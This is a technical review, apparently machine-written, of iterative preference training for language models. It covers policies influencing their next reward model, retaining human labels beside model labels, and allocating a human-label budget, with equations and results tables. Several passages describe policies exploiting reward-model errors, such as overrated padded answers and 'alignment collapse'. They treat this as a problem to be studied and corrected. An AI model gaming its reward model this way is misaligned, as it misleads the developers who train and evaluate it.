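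Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the parameters of a reward model fitted to labels on that policy's answers. The policy's objective $J$ is its average reward minus the KL penalty. A small change in $\theta$ affects the objective directly, and also indirectly through the next reward model:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

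Standard training follows the first term and treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term parameter steering. They show that including it is equivalent to training the policy on a corrected reward for each answer:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\,I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the answer's influence, meaning how the reward model's parameters would move if that answer counted slightly more in training. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average reward. An answer gets a bonus if training on it would raise the reward model's scores for the policy, and a deduction if it would lower them.

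A simplified case shows what this does. Suppose each answer has a true quality $U$, the reward model learns by reducing the squared error $\frac12(r-U)^2$, and only the answer's effect on its own score matters. The gradient of the error is $(r-U)\nabla r$, so one training step of size $\eta$ changes the score by about

$$-\eta\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$$

Suppose $\eta\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2=0.1$. A training step on a twelve-page answer that scores 5 but is worth only 2 lowers its score by 0.3. A step on a short answer that scores 1 but is worth 2 raises its score by 0.1. A policy that takes the next reward model into account would therefore treat overrated answers as slightly worse than their scores and underrated ones as slightly better.

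When people label only the policy's own answers, the new labels can correct overrated answers but not underrated ones. The policy writes many overrated answers, so people mark them down and the next reward model learns from that. But the policy stops writing underrated answers because their scores are low, so no pair contains them and new labels can't raise their scores. Retained labels from the first round may still cover them, since the starting policy did write short answers.

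Developers do little to search for such answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls the usual way of collecting answers in rounds passive because it relies only on the policy's own randomness.

Gauthier and colleagues also define "alignment collapse," a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. The simplified formula does not produce this loop by itself, because accurate labels on an overrated answer lower its score. In their experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model could substantially improve ordinary training. A reward model that is too simple cannot correct one score without distorting others, so correct labels may leave it with errors that the policy can exploit.

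The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is generally not true of large neural networks. It identifies a term that standard training leaves out, but experiments are needed to show how much harm this omission does in practice.

### Correcting for the policy's influence

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term to the policy's reward, a method they call foresighted policy optimization. Computing the term exactly requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the reward model has parameters, so they use the approximation from the simplified case. That approximation still requires knowing the true quality $U$. Their practical version instead estimates the correction from the difference between the scores that the last two reward models assigned to the same answer. If the newer model scores twelve-page answers lower than the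 older one did, the method reduces their reward further, on the assumption that the decline will continue. A similar estimate works for preference pairs.

The first experiment used a task without text. Each "answer" was a list of ten numbers, and its true quality depended on how close it came to a target. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the latest 50 examples. Each iteration added five examples, so the model used data from only the last ten iterations. Over 4,000 iterations, the ordinary policy approached the target and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The correction used the true quality, which a developer would not know.

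The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, as the policy. A frozen Llama-3.2-1B supplied the preference labels in place of people. In each of 500 iterations the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, and training, with or without the correction, reinforced the highest-scoring answer. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the finished policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

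| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate of the first, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the judge's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from past scores, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Using the judge's preferences, against estimating from past scores | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

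The 63.2% result partly reflects extra supervision. The version that consulted the judge used the judge's preferences both to select the policy's answers and to train the reward model, whereas ordinary training used them only for the reward model. The version that estimated the correction from past scores is a fairer comparison. Its advantage is small, and almost half the questions ended in ties. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which considers only an advantage in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give 0.057.

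The setup also favored the conditions under which Gauthier and colleagues' theory predicts problems, because they trained only the last layer of the reward model, which restricts what it can learn. The win rates show that the corrected policies were better than the ordinary one, but not whether the ordinary policy collapsed over the 500 iterations, as the theory describes, or just improved more slowly. They describe the language-model experiments as a proof of concept with limited scale.

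A developer could address the same blind spots without changing the policy's reward, by keeping old labels or having people compare the policy's answers with those of the starting policy or another model. Ziegler and colleagues collected similar comparisons to measure progress. In some questions, two of the four answers came from the original model and two from the current policy, and they added the resulting labels to the reward model's training data.

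### Varying the human share over several rounds

None of these experiments varied the proportion of human to model labels. Ziegler and colleagues used only human labels, and Wolf and colleagues used a simulated human for every label. Their results therefore apply to whether to keep or replace old labels when the judge is equally good throughout. They do not show what happens when a weaker judge provides nine tenths of the fresh labels.

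*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer, since it combines human and model labels over several rounds. People first label a set of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then label more pairs, guided by the human judgments and prioritizing pairs similar to those the current reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. However, the pairs come from public datasets, not from a policy that changes in response to the reward model. A final stage selects data at large scale without further human supervision.

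A limited search, mainly of preprints since June 2025, found no experiment that uses real people as judges and varies both the human share of labels and the number of rounds, though one may exist. Cost is a plausible reason that researchers use simulated humans instead. With eight seeds, four rounds and 1,000 labels a round, a single configuration with a human share of 100% would take 32,000 human labels. Adding configurations with shares of 50% and 10% brings the total to 51,200. Testing all three under both replacement and accumulation doubles it to 102,400, or roughly $100,000 at a dollar a label. Human evaluation of the finished policies would take about 3,000 more judgments per comparison if the researchers followed Ziegler and colleagues and asked three people about each of 1,024 examples.

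## Experiments that keep original preference data beside model labels

A developer who stops buying human labels can still include the old ones in every round's training set. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps a model that otherwise learns from its own labels. The original labels helped, but the gain depended on the model and was small once the researchers corrected a bias toward long answers. The original labels came from GPT-4, although the paper calls them human.

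### How a round of DICE works

DICE starts from a model already trained with DPO on a preference dataset. The model can judge its own answers with the implied scores that result from DPO. In each round, the policy generates 16 answers to every prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implied scores form a pair. The researchers draw a share γ of the 9,600 training pairs from the original dataset and the rest from the new pairs. They then run DPO with the current policy as both the starting point and the reference model.

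The share γ is the fraction of the whole training set that consists of retained labels. It differs from the human share $p$, which is zero here because nobody labels new pairs. γ stays constant because model labels from earlier rounds are dropped, and it would shrink if they accumulated. Bertrand and colleagues analyze the same arrangement for generative models, where γ = 0.5 corresponds to one synthetic item per real one.

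The implied scores strongly favored longer answers. In the first round with Zephyr-7B, an open model built on Mistral 7B, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty, α times the answer's length, and searched for the α that made winners and losers about equally long. With α = 0.023, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter than the losers.

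### How much the original labels added

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Zephyr scored 12.69% before the first round of DICE and the following after it:

| Length penalty | Original share γ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
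|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| None | 0.5 | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| α = 0.023 | 0 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| α = 0.023 | 0.5 | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |

The original labels added 2.6 points without the length penalty. With it, they added 0.15 points, and the raw win rate fell. The penalty alone added 5.6 points. If a developer can measure a bias in the model labels, correcting it directly may help much more than mixing in the original labels.

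The original labels did not shorten the answers when there was no penalty, although winners and losers in the original pairs are about equally long. In the earlier calculation for systematic error, making half the labels unbiased halves the error after one round. Here the answers stayed as long as before, so the 2.6 points must have come from something other than shorter answers.

More rounds could make the original labels more valuable, because errors in model labels have longer to build up. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds with five shares on Zephyr and six on a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The table below gives their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, with Mistral Large as the judge for Arena-Hard. Each score appears to come from the better of the two rounds, since the Zephyr score matches round one for γ = 0 and round two for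 γ = 0.5.

| Original share γ | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 0.1 | not run | not run | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 0.25 | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

On Zephyr, an even mixture of original and model labels scored highest on AlpacaEval 2, 1.8 points above the model's own labels alone. If the table lists the better round, Zephyr gained nothing from a second round on its own labels but gained 1.7 points from a second round on the even mixture. This fits the idea that keeping the original labels matters more in later rounds.

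The evidence is weak, though. A share of 0.25 scored worse than both 0 and 0.5, which is hard to explain except by noise. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and on Arena-Hard the confidence intervals for 0 and 0.5 overlap.

On Llama-3, the best share of original labels was 0.1, which beat using none by 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tied with it on Arena-Hard. A share of 0.5 lowered the score by 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.9 on Arena-Hard. Chen and colleagues explain that a better model writes better training data and so needs less of the original data. They chose the share, γ, by its score on AlpacaEval 2, which could have made the method look better than it is. To check, they chose γ on one benchmark and tested it on the other, and the chosen share held up for both models, apart from the tie on Arena-Hard.

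### Original labels alone, and a third round

At γ = 1, every round trains on the original pairs again. Zephyr's score rose from 12.69 to 13.40 in the first round, then fell to 4.58 in the second. When the researchers kept the same reference model in both rounds, the score still fell, to 4.96. Llama-3's score instead rose from 18.20 to 22.29 and then to 22.50, well below the 27.55 it reached with a small share of original pairs.

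Chen and colleagues attribute Zephyr's collapse to stale data and overfitting. They argue that old pairs stop being useful because the DPO loss on a pair can fall to zero if the policy makes the losing answer improbable enough, and the loss does not penalize bad answers that appear in no pair. Suppose the policy writes a padded answer to some prompt 60% of the time, and that answer is not in the original dataset. The probability of the best answer then cannot exceed 40%, however often the developer reruns DPO on that dataset. If the developer samples new answers from the policy, the padded one will almost certainly be among them, and a judge that recognizes the padding can mark it down.

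This argument explains why the original pairs stop helping, but not why Zephyr lost two thirds of its score. Overfitting is the more likely cause, because the pairs came from the dataset the model had already trained on.

Mixing in original labels did not prevent a decline in the third round either. Zephyr fell from 20.71 to 14.02 and Llama-3 from 27.55 to 20.61, with γ unchanged. A baseline in which the model judged its own answers using a written scoring prompt also declined in round three. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed, but did not test this. Their best results came after two rounds, or three counting the initial DPO.

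### GPT-4 labeled the "human" data

The original dataset in these experiments is UltraFeedback, which Chen and colleagues describe as human preference data, although GPT-4 rated its answers. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when a training set combines a small model's labels with those of a much stronger model, used in place of human labels.

That substitution probably makes the retained labels look better than human labels would. GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2, so training on GPT-4's preferences can raise the score by teaching the model what the judge prefers. On Arena-Hard, where a Mistral model judged, γ = 0.5 beat γ = 0 by only 0.8 points on Zephyr. The retained labels also carry whatever biases GPT-4 has, and the experiment would not reveal them.

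Other papers on repeated preference training share the problem. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a few thousand UltraFeedback labels as its "gold" labels and presents them as human annotation. A developer who relies on such results should check who produced the dataset's labels. Labels bought from people can have the same weakness if the labelers consult a chatbot.

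### Human data at the start only

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, come closer to testing with real human data whether a good start makes it unnecessary to keep the original data in every round. They used 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, to train Meta's Llama 2 70B to follow instructions. They also trained it to judge answers on a five-point scale, using 1,630 example evaluations. The model wrote these evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose rankings of the answers agreed with those of humans.

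The two DPO rounds made no further use of the human data. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each answer three times, and trained on pairs made from the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. Round one used 3,964 pairs, and round two replaced them with a set of 6,942. In the terms used here, this is replacement with a human share of zero and no retained labels.

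The model kept improving anyway. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%, and its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Theory predicts the opposite, that a model labeling its own data will drift. But the answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and scores fell slightly on several knowledge and reasoning tests. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to run out eventually, but they stopped while scores were still rising, so their study does not show when.

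A small set of 1,630 human judging examples improved the model's judgment more than two later rounds of self-training did. The examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the self-training added three points. In a run without the examples, the model gave nearly every answer a score of 4, so most pairs were ties. That left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the resulting policies performed far worse.

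The improvement in judgment may not be reliable. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the same method, with added length control, for four iterations and measured the judge's agreement with human choices on Open Assistant data. Agreement was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%, with no upward trend, while the policy's score on a test with two-turn conversations rose from 7.91 to 8.03. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a judge that stops improving as the weak point of such loops, because its feedback stops improving too and the policy starts to exploit its errors.

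Kim and colleagues started with even less data, training Mistral 7B by DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3% of the dataset. They then had the model label its own answers to 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts in three successive rounds, without reusing the original pairs. The length-controlled win rate was 9.03% after DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone and 15.39% after the three rounds of self-labeling. A model trained once on the full dataset reached 11.75%.

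The number of original labels still made a large difference. The table shows the win rate before and after two rounds of self-labeling for different numbers of original labels.

| Share of UltraFeedback labels used at the start | After DPO on those labels | After two rounds of self-labeling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7.85% | 10.36% |
| 1.7% | 7.68% | 12.36% |
| 3.3% | 9.03% | 16.23% |
| 10% | 11.37% | 18.52% |

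The gap between the smallest and largest starting sets grew from 3.5 points to 8.2. Self-labeling seems to amplify the quality of the start instead of making up for a poor one. The length-controlled rate also stopped improving after the second round, falling from 16.23% to 15.39% in the third. Answers averaged 2,749 characters after round two, compared with 901 before any preference training.

Kim and colleagues repeated the two-round run with three random selections of 2,000 starting pairs and got length-controlled scores of 16.23, 13.77 and 16.38. The 2.6-point spread from the choice of starting pairs alone is larger than the 1.8-point advantage that DICE found for keeping half of the training set original.

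### Keeping the original labels in the judge

Although Kim and colleagues dropped the starting labels from the training set, those labels kept influencing the judge. Like DICE, their method scores an answer by how much likelier the policy has made it than a reference model did. But they kept the reference fixed at the model from before any preference training, while DICE moves it forward every round. In round two, the fixed-reference score splits into two parts:

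$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before preference training, $\pi_0$ is the model after DPO on the original labels, and $\pi_1$ is the model after one round on its own labels. The last term is what the model learned from the original labels. A judge that uses $\pi_0$ as the reference omits that term and scores answers only by what the model learned from its own labels.

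Kim and colleagues compared a fixed reference with a moving one in round two, starting from a model that scored 10.57%. The fixed reference raised the score to 15.08%, and the moving reference raised it to 13.73%. Using PairRM, an outside reward model trained on roughly 500,000 pairs that included several sets of human labels, raised it to 13.57%. They think PairRM became less accurate as the policy's answers moved away from the data PairRM was trained on.

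The split also suggests how retained labels help in DICE. The round-two judge reflects only what was learned in round one, so if round one used no original pairs, the judge has no direct link to them. With γ = 0.5, half of what the judge learned comes from original labels. A developer who runs DPO in rounds can therefore preserve the influence of old labels on the judge by fixing the reference, without adding training data. No experiment here combined the fixed reference with retained labels.

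### Gains without any new human labels

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, went further and updated a separate reward model from the policy's own progress. Their method first trains the policy by DPO on labels from the reward model. It then pairs answers from the new policy with answers from the old one, assumes the new ones are better, and trains the reward model on those pairs. Before training the reward model, it removes pairs in which the current reward model scores the new answer below the old one by more than the standard deviation of its scores for the old answers.

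With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% in the first round and 54.1% in the second. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% after three rounds. On Arena-Hard, Shi and colleagues' method scored 38.4%, compared with 34.7% for iterative DPO. They credit the updated reward model for the difference and note that their policy trained on only two thirds of the prompts.

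Part of that advantage existed before any update to the reward model. The first round used the same original reward model as the baseline but scored 38.4% to the baseline's 33.6%, probably because the method saves several versions of the policy during each round and keeps the one that, according to the reward model, most often beats the previous policy. The second round widened the lead over the baseline at the same stage from 4.8 to 10.7 points, which is more plausibly an effect of updating the reward model.

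These gains are evidence against the claim that every round needs human labels, but they cover only one update of the reward model. The method relies on the newer policy writing better answers. If the policy has instead started to exploit the reward model, the method will label overrated answers as better, and the filter won't remove them because it uses the same reward model. The starting reward model was also one of the strongest of its size on a standard benchmark. A weaker starting model, or five rounds of updates, could give a different result.

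### Original human data that needs correcting

All the arguments for keeping human labels depend on the original data being good enough to reuse. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied what to do when it is not. They produced unreliable example answers, rather than preference labels, by having a small language model write them and by asking human workers to write them under time pressure.

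Models trained on these flawed answers outperformed them but still learned many of the errors. Further rounds of DPO hardly helped when the small model also supplied the comparisons. With a weak KL penalty, the policy overoptimized the bad labels, and with a strong one, it could not move far enough to unlearn the mistakes in its starting data.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the dataset. The developer splits the example answers into two halves and trains one model on each. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts it has not seen, because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in the answers it trained on. A judge compares each new answer with the original. Preferred new answers replace the originals, up to 15% of the dataset per round in the simulated tests. A new model then trains from scratch on the revised dataset, so it does not inherit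 the previous model's errors.

On mathematics, database code and safe instruction following, this method beat DPO whenever a small model supplied both the answers and the comparisons. In the human study, workers spent one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute on each comparison. In both rounds, they preferred the model's answer to the human-written one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions, but the researchers replaced at most 10% of the answers per round. One worker had wrongly explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps. The refined data improved the model more than DPO did with the same number of comparisons.

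The corrections needed someone to judge them. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same fraction of answers without any comparisons, performance got worse. Fresh judgments decided which old items to keep, so the result supports using them as much as it undermines trust in old data. The study did not try the corresponding step for preference data, which would be to have people judge some old pairs again. It also used human data that was weak by design, so it does not show how common such errors are in the datasets that developers buy.

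### When old labels are a poor anchor

The earlier calculation for systematic error can show when retained labels do harm. Suppose the original labels have an error $b$ of their own, such as how many points they overrate long answers by. Model labels pass on a fraction $a$ of the latest model's error and add $\delta$. If the share of original labels is γ, the error settles at

$$\theta_\infty=\frac{\gamma b+(1-\gamma)\delta}{1-a(1-\gamma)}$$

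Without any original labels, and with $a$ below 1, the error settles at $\delta/(1-a)$. Retaining original labels lowers the error only if $b$ is smaller than that. For example, with $a=0.8$ and $\delta=0.1$, training on the model's own labels alone leads to an error of 0.5. Keeping original labels at half of the training set lowers the error to 0.25 if they overrate length by 0.2 points ($b=0.2$), but raises it to 0.92 if they overrate length by a full point ($b=1$). In Ye and colleagues' tests, the models that outperformed their flawed training answers passed on only some of the mistakes, which corresponds to $a$ below 1.

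So old labels become a worse anchor as the model's judgments become more accurate than the labelers'. The Llama-3 results fit this, since more original data made a stronger model worse, but noise and coverage, which the calculation leaves out, could also explain them. Old labels are also a poor anchor if people consistently rewarded the wrong thing. For example, the labels that led Ziegler and colleagues' policies to copy whole sentences would reinforce copying in every round that reused them.

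Even good labels can fail if the set is small and the model sees it too often. At γ = 0.5, each DICE round draws 4,800 pairs from a pool of about 10,000. A developer can check for overfitting by holding some of the original pairs out of training. If the policy ranks the training pairs correctly far more often than the held-out ones, it is memorizing the old labels, and their share should go down.

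## Studies of where a limited budget of human labels helps most

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer with a small budget has to choose which rounds, pairs, prompts and people to spend it on, and whether to keep some labels out of training to check the labeling model. Researchers have mostly studied these choices one at a time, using a reward model, a small language model or an existing dataset in place of people.

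### Early rounds or late rounds

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, compared three ways of dividing 30,000 prompts among three rounds of DPO. Their policy was Llama-3-8B, first trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. PairRM, the outside reward model that Kim and colleagues also tried, labeled the pairs in place of people. The table shows how often PairRM and GPT-4, acting as judges, each preferred the final policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 to GPT-4's own.

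| Prompts in rounds one, two and three | Win rate according to PairRM | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The researchers recommend using more of the labels in early rounds, because a better early policy generates better pairs for later ones. The results support this only weakly. The even split scored slightly higher with PairRM, the simulated human. With GPT-4 as judge, the early-heavy schedule scored 0.4 points higher than the even one, but a 13% win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Saving half of the budget for the last round scored worst with both judges, though by small margins.

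A policy trained on all the prompts in a single round also did worse than one trained in three rounds. This fits the poor results that Christiano and colleagues got from collecting every label at the start.

Because PairRM supplied every label, labeling errors could not build up from one round to the next. When models supply most of the labels, the best time to use people depends on what the developer does with old data. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for systematic error, that people label all of round one and the latest model labels the later rounds, adding an error of δ each time. The developer can afford one more batch of human labels somewhere in rounds two to five. The error after round five is then:

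| When people label the extra batch | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| All of it in round two | 3δ | 0.78δ |
| A quarter in each round | 2.05δ | 0.86δ |
| All of it in round five | 0 | 0.87δ |

Under replacement, the best time to use human labels is the last round, because the developer has discarded any earlier ones by then. But the policies of rounds two to four would then train on no human labels. Under accumulation, the timing changes the error by only 0.09δ, so the developer can choose it based on coverage. Only labels from late rounds cover the late policies' answers, and a developer who accumulates data can save part of the budget for them with almost no extra drift.

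### Close pairs or confident ones

Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence on which pairs to label. For each of 20,000 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers, which form 28 pairs. A pair's margin is the gap between its two answers' implied DPO scores. They compared labeling the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin and a random pair. They also ranked pairs across prompts in the same way and labeled only part of the list.

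Labeling small-margin pairs worked better than labeling random pairs, and labeling large-margin pairs worked worst. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 significantly lowered the policy's win rate. In a three-round test with 5,000 labels a round, the policy trained on small-margin pairs improved every round, while the policy trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse.

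This may be because a label on a small-margin pair is more likely to correct the policy. The policy's own ranking agreed with PairRM on only 54% to 55% of small-margin pairs, barely better than guessing, compared with 61% to 63% of large-margin pairs.

The DPO loss adds a second reason. It gives each labeled pair a weight in training equal to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite verdict. A label that confirms a 95% prediction has a weight of 0.05, and one that contradicts it has a weight of 0.95. A pair that the model considers a toss-up has a weight of 0.5 either way. Suppose the model is 95% sure of its choice on many pairs and is right on a fraction $r$ of them. The average weight of those labels is

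$$0.05\,r+0.95\,(1-r)$$

At $r=0.63$ this is 0.38, so close pairs still have a larger effect. Confident pairs have the larger effect only when $r$ is below one half, which means the model's confident choices are wrong more often than right.

Labeling only the pairs that a reward model scores closely can miss an error that the policy has learned to exploit. Suppose the reward model scores twelve-page answers five points too high, and people would nearly always pick the short answer instead. The model favors the long answer by a large margin, so a developer who labels only close pairs never gets a human label on that comparison. The close pairs compare two twelve-page answers, whose scores are similar because the same error raises both. Labels on these pairs provide little information about whether answers should be that long.

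Milder biases still show up in close pairs. If the model overrates long answers by one point, it gives a long answer the same score as a short one that is truly one point better. People pick the short answer 73% of the time, so their labels reveal the bias. Small margins are therefore a reasonable guide to moderate errors but a poor guide to severe ones. The average accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured cannot show whether their policy had any severe errors.

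If labels already exist, a developer can use them to find the pairs that a model gets confidently wrong. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) subtracted the model's implied score for the rejected answer from its implied score for the preferred one, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. A pair that the model gets badly wrong has a negative gap, so it is selected before pairs whose answers score about the same. One of their four datasets, SHP, has 385,000 human preference labels. A reward model trained on the selected tenth of SHP scored 70.6% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 70.1% for the full set and 68.8% for a random tenth.

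On the three datasets with synthetic labels, training on the selected tenth gave lower overall scores than training on the full set. On one of them, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. A negative gap can also mean that the label is wrong, and the method cannot tell this apart from a bad prediction. The method can help a developer choose which retained human labels to reuse when the training set has to stay small, but it does not reduce the cost of new labels.

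Yang and colleagues point out that they counted every label as equally expensive. People may take longer to judge two similar answers and may disagree more about them, while a reward model needs the same amount of compute for any pair. Close pairs could therefore be less useful when real people do the labeling. On some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, choosing pairs by how much the reward models disagreed did worse than choosing at random, even when a program supplied noise-free labels.

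### Prompts on which the model keeps failing

A developer can also choose pairs by prompt, and send people the prompts that the model handles worst. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works even if the outside labels are mostly wrong. These labels are answers to prompts, not preferences, and the proof also relies on a checker that can tell whether the model's answer is good or bad.

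Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes $k$ answers to every prompt, and the checker looks for a good one.
2. If there is a good answer, it joins the training set with a weight of 1.
3. The outside labeler supplies one answer to each of the remaining prompts. These answers join the training set unchecked, and together they have a weight of $\alpha$.
4. The next model trains on everything gathered so far.

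The theorem requires the labeler to be right on at least a fraction $\beta$ of any set of prompts it receives, but nobody has to know which answers are right. The theorem also assumes perfect training, so that if 30% of the weight on a prompt belongs to one answer, the new model gives that answer 30% of the time.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$. In round one there is no model, so the labeler answers every prompt and gets at least a tenth right. The next model reproduces those answers, and the checker identifies the good ones. The other prompts go back to the labeler, who again gets at least a tenth right, so the set of failing prompts shrinks to at most 90% of its size each round.

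Earlier wrong answers stay in the training set but lose influence. The weight $\alpha$ is fixed and fewer prompts share it each round, so a prompt's newest answer weighs more than its previous one. If the set shrinks by exactly a tenth each round and the newest answer has a weight of 1, the older ones weigh 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, which add up to at most 9. When the labeler gets the prompt right, the good answer therefore has at least a tenth of the weight, and the model writes it at least 10% of the time. With enough samples, the checker will almost certainly find a good answer. Each round after that adds another good answer with a weight of 1, and the good answers soon outweigh the wrong ones.

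To reach a model that answers a random prompt correctly with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the number of rounds $T$ and the number of samples $k$ for a set of $|P|$ prompts must satisfy

$$T\ge\frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1,\qquad k\ge\frac{2\log T+\log|P|}{\beta}$$

The guarantee then holds with probability at least $1-1/T$. For $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.05$, the three terms are 36.9, 20 and 1, so 58 rounds are enough. With 7,000 prompts, the model must write about 170 answers to each prompt in every round. If the labeler were right half the time, 13 rounds would be enough.

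If the labeler is right only a tenth of the time ($\beta=0.1$), in the worst case they supply ten answers per prompt, or $|P|/\beta$ in total. After five rounds, 59% of the prompts could still lack a good answer from the labeler. The condition that is harder to meet is that the labeler stays right a tenth of the time on whatever prompts remain. Amin and colleagues note that people who can solve the easiest coding problems may solve far fewer of those left over. They suggest that people could instead correct the latest model's nearly right answers, which would keep $\beta$ from falling toward zero.

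The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. The outside labeler was the same model without any fine-tuning. It had a fixed number of attempts per round, so it could make more attempts at each problem as the list of failures got shorter. If any attempt at a problem was right, the labeler passed on its correct answers. Otherwise, it passed on a wrong one.

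The table shows accuracy after five rounds. A training problem counts as solved if at least one of 8 attempts (GSM8K) or 32 attempts (MBPP) was right.

| Training data | GSM8K, training | GSM8K, test | MBPP, training | MBPP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.6% | 21.9% | 69.8% | 27.4% |
| Human-written answers, one round | 74.4% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 25.8% |
| Model's own answers, unchecked | 39.3% | 15.3% | 39.6% | 19.4% |
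| Model's own answers, checked | 72.8% | 37.1% | 69.0% | 32.0% |
| Checked answers and outside answers to random problems | 78.3% | 42.0% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Checked answers and outside answers to failed problems | 84.3% | 44.6% | 84.0% | 32.8% |

Sending the outside answers to failed problems raised training accuracy on both benchmarks. On the GSM8K test, using outside answers added 4.9 points, and sending them to failed problems instead of random ones added another 2.6. In a second version, where half of the outside answers were wrong, sending them to failed problems added only 1.2 points. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

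On the MBPP test, focusing scored 0.6 points below choosing problems at random in the first version and 0.2 points below in the second, where it also scored below using no outside answers. Amin and colleagues suspect that the training set, with fewer than 400 problems, is too small for the model to generalize from. Their theorem covers only the prompts in the training set, so an improvement there need not carry over to new prompts.

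For preference training, the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to check answers. An answer key or a test program can recognize a correct solution, but nothing comparable exists for a request for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career. A developer would probably use the reward model instead, and its mistakes would then affect which prompts are sent to people. Suppose the model has no good answer to a prompt, and the reward model wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. With 170 samples, the chance that at least one bad answer passes is 82%. The algorithm would then add that overrated answer with a weight of 1 and never send the prompt to a person.

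### Whether hard or easy examples teach more

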